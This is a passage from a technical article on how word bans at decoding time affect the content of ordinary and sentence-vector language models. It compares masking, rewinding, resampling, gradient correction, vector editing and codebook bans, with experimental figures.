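Rhyme is also a special case, because a rhyming poem requires a particular sound at a predictable place. In general text, Ma and Rui tried to use a model's current hidden state to predict the token it would write eight positions later. They did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was.

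### A rough sentence vector inside an ordinary model

A model can represent a topic without having chosen the exact words. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested this with SONAR, the encoder and decoder that the Large Concept Model uses. They trained a linear map from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at a paragraph break to the SONAR vector of the paragraph that the model would write next. SONAR's decoder then turned the predicted vector into text.

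The text was at least in a related general domain 76% of the time, compared with 4% for text generated from a blank prompt. But only 3% of the texts matched the real paragraph in moderate detail, compared with 17% when a model was given the paragraph's first five tokens. So an ordinary model's hidden states contain something like a sentence vector, but a very vague one.

Hanna and Ameisen object to treating this kind of readability as planning. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its later numbers are predictable even if it hasn't planned them, and a classifier can read information that the model never uses. Another test by Pochinkov and colleagues partly answers this objection. They copied the hidden states from the paragraph break into an otherwise blank prompt and let Llama continue. Llama wrote about a related subject 43% of the time, so the model itself could use at least some of the information.

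Under a word ban, a plan this vague would probably keep the next paragraph on the same subject but not determine its claims. For example, the paragraph would still be about the committee, but it could report either a rejection or an approval.

### Banning the words that steer reasoning

Some of the clearest measurements of bans in ordinary models come from attempts to shorten their written reasoning. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before they check a step or try another approach. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the logits of such words and saved about 1,000 tokens per response on mathematics problems, with little loss of accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalised 50 similar tokens and shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23%, while accuracy stayed the same or improved; penalising random tokens had almost no effect.

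These words contain no claim about the problem, yet discouraging them changes how the model goes on to solve it. The same penalty would have no effect during Coconut's continuous thoughts, because the model produces no words there to penalize.

Sometimes the model takes the same step using different words. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after "Wait" was suppressed, other words could still introduce a necessary check, which is close to a paraphrase. The stable accuracy also suggests that many answers don't depend on the exact reasoning steps, although average accuracy can also stay stable when some answers become correct and others become wrong.

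### Rewinding instead of masking

Developers also ban phrases that language models overuse. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often in creative writing as people do. The paper also compares an ordinary token ban with a program that lets the model finish a banned phrase, rewinds to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again.

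A GPT-5 judge scored the unrestricted model's writing at 67.8 out of 100. With 8,000 banned patterns, the token ban lowered the score to 28, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Rewinding removed every banned pattern and left the quality slightly above the unrestricted model's. But it reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. To avoid this slowdown, Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the patterns, which removed 83% to 92% of them with almost no loss of quality.

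The comparison probably overstates how much harm a well-designed mask would do, because the token ban blocked the first token of each pattern and therefore every other word that starts with that token.

Rewinding can also allow a banned word when it has no good substitute. In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "Tapestry" has a probability of 99%. A mild penalty cuts this to 0.99%, but the next candidate, "Mural", has only 0.05%. The program discards candidates with less than a tenth of the top probability, so it drops "Mural" and writes "Tapestry" despite the ban.

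Rewinding to the start of a phrase doesn't undo an earlier plan. In the carrot couplet, the program would return to the position just before "rabbit", with "like a starving" still in place. It would have to go back several more words so that Claude could write a different line.

Feedback can also help when "Elara" is banned. An ordinary model that writes "Nadia" instead gets that name back as input and can keep using it, while SONAR's decoder might switch to "Freya" in the next sentence.

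### A difference in kind or in degree?

The argument for a difference in kind rests on how the models are built. A ban on words cannot affect the Coconut thoughts or predicted sentence vector that precede them, while an ordinary model has no comparable stage between its words. The experiments with "wait" show how far the effects of a ban can spread, and Ma and Rui's results on general text suggest that the model often has no detailed plan to keep following after a ban.

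Ordinary and vector-level models arguably differ only in degree, because both can determine some content before they produce the words, wherever that content is stored. Claude had chosen "rabbit" before it started the line, and an output ban would have left that choice in place. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so large current models may plan more in advance than the open models in most of these studies. Vector-level models also don't always fix the meaning first, since regression models can produce vectors that average several possible meanings.

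The difference in kind between ordinary and continuous-vector models determines only which computations a ban can affect. Whether the ban produces a paraphrase depends more on how settled those computations are and on what the decoder ranks next after the banned word, both of which vary by degree. An ordinary model with a firm plan could keep its meaning under a ban better than a sentence-vector model whose vector averages several possible sentences.

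A direct test would be to ban a planned word at the output of an ordinary model and let the model write several more sentences. If the later text kept returning to the original plan, the model would be behaving much like one that continues from its own sentence vectors. If the text followed the substitute instead, the written words would have influenced the model more than its plan did.

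## How could a ban be made to change the content?

A ban can change what a model plans to say only if the program applies it at the stage where the model produces its vectors. The program could draw another vector, correct the vector with gradients, edit it directly, or build it from discrete units and ban some of those units. Researchers have built parts of each method, but nobody appears to have published a word ban that uses any of them on a sentence-vector model.

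### Drawing another vector

The simplest method is to discard any sentence that contains a banned word. The model draws a sentence vector, and the decoder turns it into text without masking banned words. If one appears, the program discards the sentence and its vector, then draws a new vector from the same context. A mask would defeat the method, because every sentence would pass on the first attempt and the program would never discard a vector.

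This produces the same probabilities as full conditioning. In a single attempt, the chance of drawing vector v and getting a sentence without the word is P(v | c) × P(word avoided | v). Let a be the sum of these chances over all vectors, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance that the program first succeeds on attempt k, and with vector v, is

(1 − a)^(k−1) × P(v | c) × P(word avoided | v)

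Adding this up over every k gives

P(v | c) × P(word avoided | v) / a

Since a is the same as P(word avoided | c), this is the formula that Bayes' rule gave earlier.

In the committee example, a = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.335, so the program needs about three draws on average (1/0.335). In 1.7% of cases, ten draws would produce no acceptable sentence, so the program would need a limit on the number of draws and a fallback, such as an ordinary mask.

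The program could also keep the vector and redraw only the sentence. The table compares the options, assuming that the decoder samples at random.

| Method | Rejection (vector A) | Postponement (vector B) | Average vectors drawn | Average sentences decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask at the decoder | 70% | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| New sentence from the same vector | 70% | 30% | 1 | 14.3 |
| New vector and new sentence | 10.4% | 89.6% | 3 | 3 |

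Redrawing only the sentence is slow because vector A produces an acceptable sentence only once in 20 attempts. But it keeps the news of the rejection, as the editor wants. Drawing a new vector, which can change the content, is better for the player who banned "spider".

The two-tower Large Concept Model has to run its denoiser again for each new vector, but the program can reuse the contextualizer's output because the earlier sentences haven't changed. Drawing three vectors therefore triples the computation needed for denoising and decoding, but not for processing the context.

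All the parts of this method exist. The Large Concept Model already draws its vectors at random, and checking a sentence for a word is easy. However, the draws may not vary enough. The default settings exaggerate the influence of the earlier sentences, so if the story is already about a spider, most new vectors may be about it too. A developer could weaken that influence to get more variety, but this would probably make the text less coherent.

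Checking one sentence at a time can also let through a sentence that is hard to continue without a banned word. "Something stirred in the web above the door" passes because it contains no banned word, even if nearly every plausible next sentence mentions a spider. The program might then need hundreds of draws to find a next sentence that passes. It could instead replace the sentence about the web, but it would have to regenerate more of the text.

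Resampling doesn't work for a model that always produces the same vector for a given context, such as the regression version of the Large Concept Model. The decoder would write the same sentence every time, so the program would never finish. SONAR-LLM has the same problem unless the program adds noise, as SONAR-LLM's released version does. Even then, the new vectors stay close to a single prediction.

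The question also determines Coconut's thoughts, so repeating the latent phase changes nothing. Models that sample their thoughts at random can produce different ones on another try, but the result may be worse. If the thoughts lead to the right answer, 42, and a developer has banned every way of writing it, the program will keep sampling until the thoughts lead to a wrong answer.

### Correcting the vector with gradients

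Gradient correction could help with models that produce only one vector. A gradient measures how much an output would change if each input number changed slightly. *SONAR-LLM* sends gradients back through a frozen decoder to train its model. A program could send them back the same way while generating text, but use them to adjust the vector instead of the model.

Suppose the decoder has turned the predicted vector v̂ into "The committee rejected the plan", and "rejected" is on the list. The program would try to reduce

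J(v) = log p("rejected" | v, "The committee") + λ‖v − v̂‖²

The first term falls as the banned word becomes less likely. The second keeps the vector close to the original, and λ sets the balance between the two. Starting from v̂, the program takes a small step that lowers J:

v ← v − η∇J(v)

where η is the size of the step. It then decodes the new vector and repeats the process until the word is gone.

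Each step needs a forward pass through the decoder's 24 layers, a backward pass that typically takes about twice as much compute, and another decoding to check the result. The added compute would be manageable for an occasional banned word but large if most sentences contained one.

This correction is only a possibility, since *SONAR-LLM* describes passing gradients through the decoder only for training. *CtrlDiff* (2025) describes a related earlier system, PPLM, which scores an ordinary language model's text for some attribute and uses the gradient of that score to change the model's hidden states.

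*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) comes closer to what a sentence-vector model would need. Its system uses diffusion to plan a continuation as a sentence vector, and a 770-million-parameter version of GPT-2 then writes the text. While the vector is still noisy, a small classifier estimates from it whether the text will have a given attribute. The classifier's gradient steers the plan before GPT-2 writes any text.

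For a word ban, the classifier would estimate whether the finished sentence will avoid the word. This would approximate full conditioning without discarding any sentences. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and then gradients with respect to v gives

∇ log P(v | c, word avoided) = ∇ log P(v | c) + ∇ log P(word avoided | v)

P(word avoided | c) drops out because it is the same for every vector. A diffusion model already approximates the first term on the right when it removes noise, and the classifier would supply the second. A developer could train the classifier on encoded sentences with and without the word, at every noise level. But each new ban list might need its own classifier, and the program would still have to check the text because the classifier would make mistakes.

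Another weakness of correcting a finished vector through the decoder is that the gradient gives the quickest way to make "rejected" less likely, which may not be the most sensible one. The smallest change that works moves the vector just far enough for another token to become more likely than "rejected". That token could be "turned" or "approved", so the outcome depends on the competing words, much as it does with a mask. But here the rest of the sentence also comes from the changed vector, so it may fit the new word better.

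*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) measured how easily moving the vectors changes a decoder's choices in ELF, a model that turns noise into one vector per token and then decodes all the vectors. Du and Ma tested eleven conditions, moving the vectors either at random or along the gradient towards the strongest competing token. Random moves changed no tokens in five conditions, while gradient moves changed every token tested in two. Moving vectors along the gradient is therefore an effective way to change a word.

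The distance to move is harder to predict. A simple estimate divides the preferred token's lead by the rate at which the lead shrinks. If "rejected" leads by 3 points and its lead shrinks by 10 points per unit of distance, another token should overtake it after 0.3 units. In Du and Ma's tests, 27 of 198 gradient moves changed the token even though they were shorter than this estimate. A program would therefore have to take small steps and decode after each one.

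An edited vector can stay close to the original even when the meaning changes. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) compared SONAR vectors for versions of a long sentence about funding that "may be available". The version with "may very well be available" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while the version with "may not be available" had 0.98. The λ term in the formula above would therefore penalise adding "very well" more than adding "not".

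### Editing the vector

A program could also change a word by adding a fixed vector. In the informal tests of SONAR described earlier, the testers encoded a row of filler symbols containing "cat" and subtracted the vector for the same row with "dog" in its place. They then added the difference to the vector v for "dog a bit dog b":

v′ = v + encode("_ _ _ cat _") − encode("_ _ _ dog _")

The decoder turned the result into "cat a bit cat b". Both instances of "dog" changed, although the filler rows contained only one animal each. To change only the second one, the testers put "dog" at the start of both rows. Applying the difference between "dog _ _ cat _" and "dog _ _ dog _" turned "dog is happy dog now" into "dog is happy cat now".

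Another edit failed. The testers tried to replace "bit" with "apple", which would have given "dog a apple dog b", but the decoder wrote "dog a likes dog b". They concluded that the decoder tends to produce valid English and wouldn't put a noun where a verb belongs. If "bit" had been a banned word, the edit would have removed it, but it would also have changed the meaning from biting to liking, which nobody had requested.

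Editing takes little compute. The program runs the encoder twice, with results it can store for reuse, then does one addition and decodes again. However, the developer has to choose a replacement for every banned word, and a program that already has the replacement could swap the words in the text instead.

In models that continue from their own vectors, editing the vector has the advantage that it can also change later text. In the example about the house, changing the vector from "sister" to "brother" would probably have made the next sentence begin with "He" instead of "She".

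The testers edited only vectors of text they had encoded themselves. Nobody appears to have tried the same edits on vectors that a Large Concept Model predicted.

### How much change a decoder tolerates

Both gradient correction and editing can produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any real sentence, and the decoder still has to turn it into text. Kersting and colleagues tested this by moving in steps from the SONAR vector of one restaurant review to that of another.

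| Distance moved | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|
| 0% and 25% | "The food in this restaurant is terrible and the service is slow." |
| 50% | "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow." |
| 75% | "The cuisine at this eatery is excellent and the service is quick." |
| 100% | "The cuisine at this eatery is excellent and the service is prompt." |

The first quarter of the move had no effect. After that, the opinion of the food changed before the opinion of the service. A small correction may therefore do nothing, and a larger one may reverse one claim while leaving another unchanged. The sentence at the halfway point is fluent, but its meaning matches neither review. Longer sentences can come out worse. A point about midway between two sentences about planning a journey decoded into nonsense about a "pernicious intercontinental journey".

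Kersting and colleagues also made ten copies of the vector for a sentence about the cost of a regulation and added a little random noise to each. All ten decoded versions kept the main estimate of $29 million, but none kept the range of $7.7 to $87 million, which became "$77–$87 million", "$7.7 million to $8.7 million" or "$7,700 to $8,700". The researchers don't report how SONAR decoded the original vector, so some of these errors may have come from SONAR rather than the noise.

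*Large Concept Models* reports a similar weakness. Noise added to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text damaged links, references, identification codes and numbers more easily than most other content. Correcting a vector to remove an adjective could therefore change a number elsewhere in the sentence.

How much a change to the vectors alters the text depends on its direction as well as its size. When Du and Ma moved the smallest ELF model's vectors in a direction associated with sentiment, about 98% of the tokens stayed the same, as they did with random noise of the same size. Moves of the same size along the two directions in which the vectors varied most left only 64% and 44% of the tokens unchanged. In the medium-sized model, one such move left 1.5% unchanged. That direction had more to do with punctuation and token boundaries than with sentiment, tense or formality.

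So whether an edit has a clear meaning may not be a reliable guide to how much it changes the text. These figures may not apply to SONAR, because ELF has a vector for each token and SONAR has one for the whole sentence.

Training can make a decoder more tolerant of noise in its input vectors. The Large Concept Model's developers fine-tuned SONAR's decoder on vectors with added noise, and its English reconstruction score on a standard set of sentences rose from 79.5 to 88.0. Its output also changed more slowly as the noise increased. With such a decoder, a program that corrects a vector should do less accidental damage to the text, but a deliberate edit might also have to be larger to have any effect.

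### Banning discrete units

The Large Concept Model's developers also built a quantised version, which assembles each sentence vector from entries in fixed lists called codebooks. It has 64 codebooks with 8,192 entries each, and every entry is itself a vector. To represent a sentence, the program finds the entry in the first codebook that is closest to the sentence's vector and subtracts it. It approximates what remains with an entry from the second codebook, and continues through all 64:

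v ≈ e(1) + e(2) + … + e(64)

The first entry gives a rough approximation, and the later ones refine it.

One variant of the model predicts each entry by assigning a logit to each of the 8,192 candidates. A program could therefore ban an entry the same way it bans a token, with almost no extra computation. This ban would act before the decoder boundary and change the vector itself. The model has been built and tested, but a ban on its entries is still hypothetical.

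The main drawback is lower text quality. When the developers rebuilt sentences from all 64 entries, the reconstruction score was about 70% of that for the original continuous vectors, though fine-tuning the decoder improved it. On the coherence test, the two-tower diffusion model scored 0.938, while the variant that predicts entries scored 0.704. A second quantised variant, which predicts a continuous vector at each step and then picks an entry near it, scored 0.847.

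Banning an entry also doesn't necessarily ban an idea. The developers created the codebooks by grouping vectors that were close together, so no entry has to stand for "spider" or "rejection". They used 15 million English sentences, so each entry in the first codebook covers more than 1,800 on average. Banning one entry would affect all of those sentences, while sentences about spiders would probably be spread over many entries. Entries in the later codebooks have even less meaning of their own, because they correct the error left by the earlier ones.

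Other entries may also add up to nearly the same vector. For example, if each vector were a single number, the first codebook might offer 0, 10 and 20, and each later one might offer −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The model would normally build 12 as 10 + 2. If a developer bans 10, the model can still build 12 as 20 − 4 − 4.

With 64 codebooks, many such detours are possible. But the model might not produce them, because it was trained only on sequences that started with the closest entry. It might instead end up at a nearby vector, which could represent a paraphrase, a different event or nothing sensible.

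### Why a list of words is not enough

All four methods can change the vector, but they still depend on a list of words to identify the unwanted content. With resampling, the probability of every vector that never leads to a banned word rises by the same factor, about three in the committee example. In the spider story, the probability of a vector for a large, hairy creature with eight legs would increase by the same factor as that of a vector for an empty room. Gradient correction stops as soon as the banned word is gone, even if the decoder writes "tarantula" instead. An edited vector or a different set of codebook entries can still lead the decoder to describe the same animal in permitted words.

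A list can also exclude content that the user would welcome. If it covers "spiders", resampling would discard "There were no spiders in the house", which the frightened player might want to read. A developer could train a classifier on examples of frightening scenes and use it to steer the vectors, as *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* does for other attributes. That might exclude the hairy creature but allow the sentence about the house. It would no longer be a word ban, though, because the examples would define the unwanted content.
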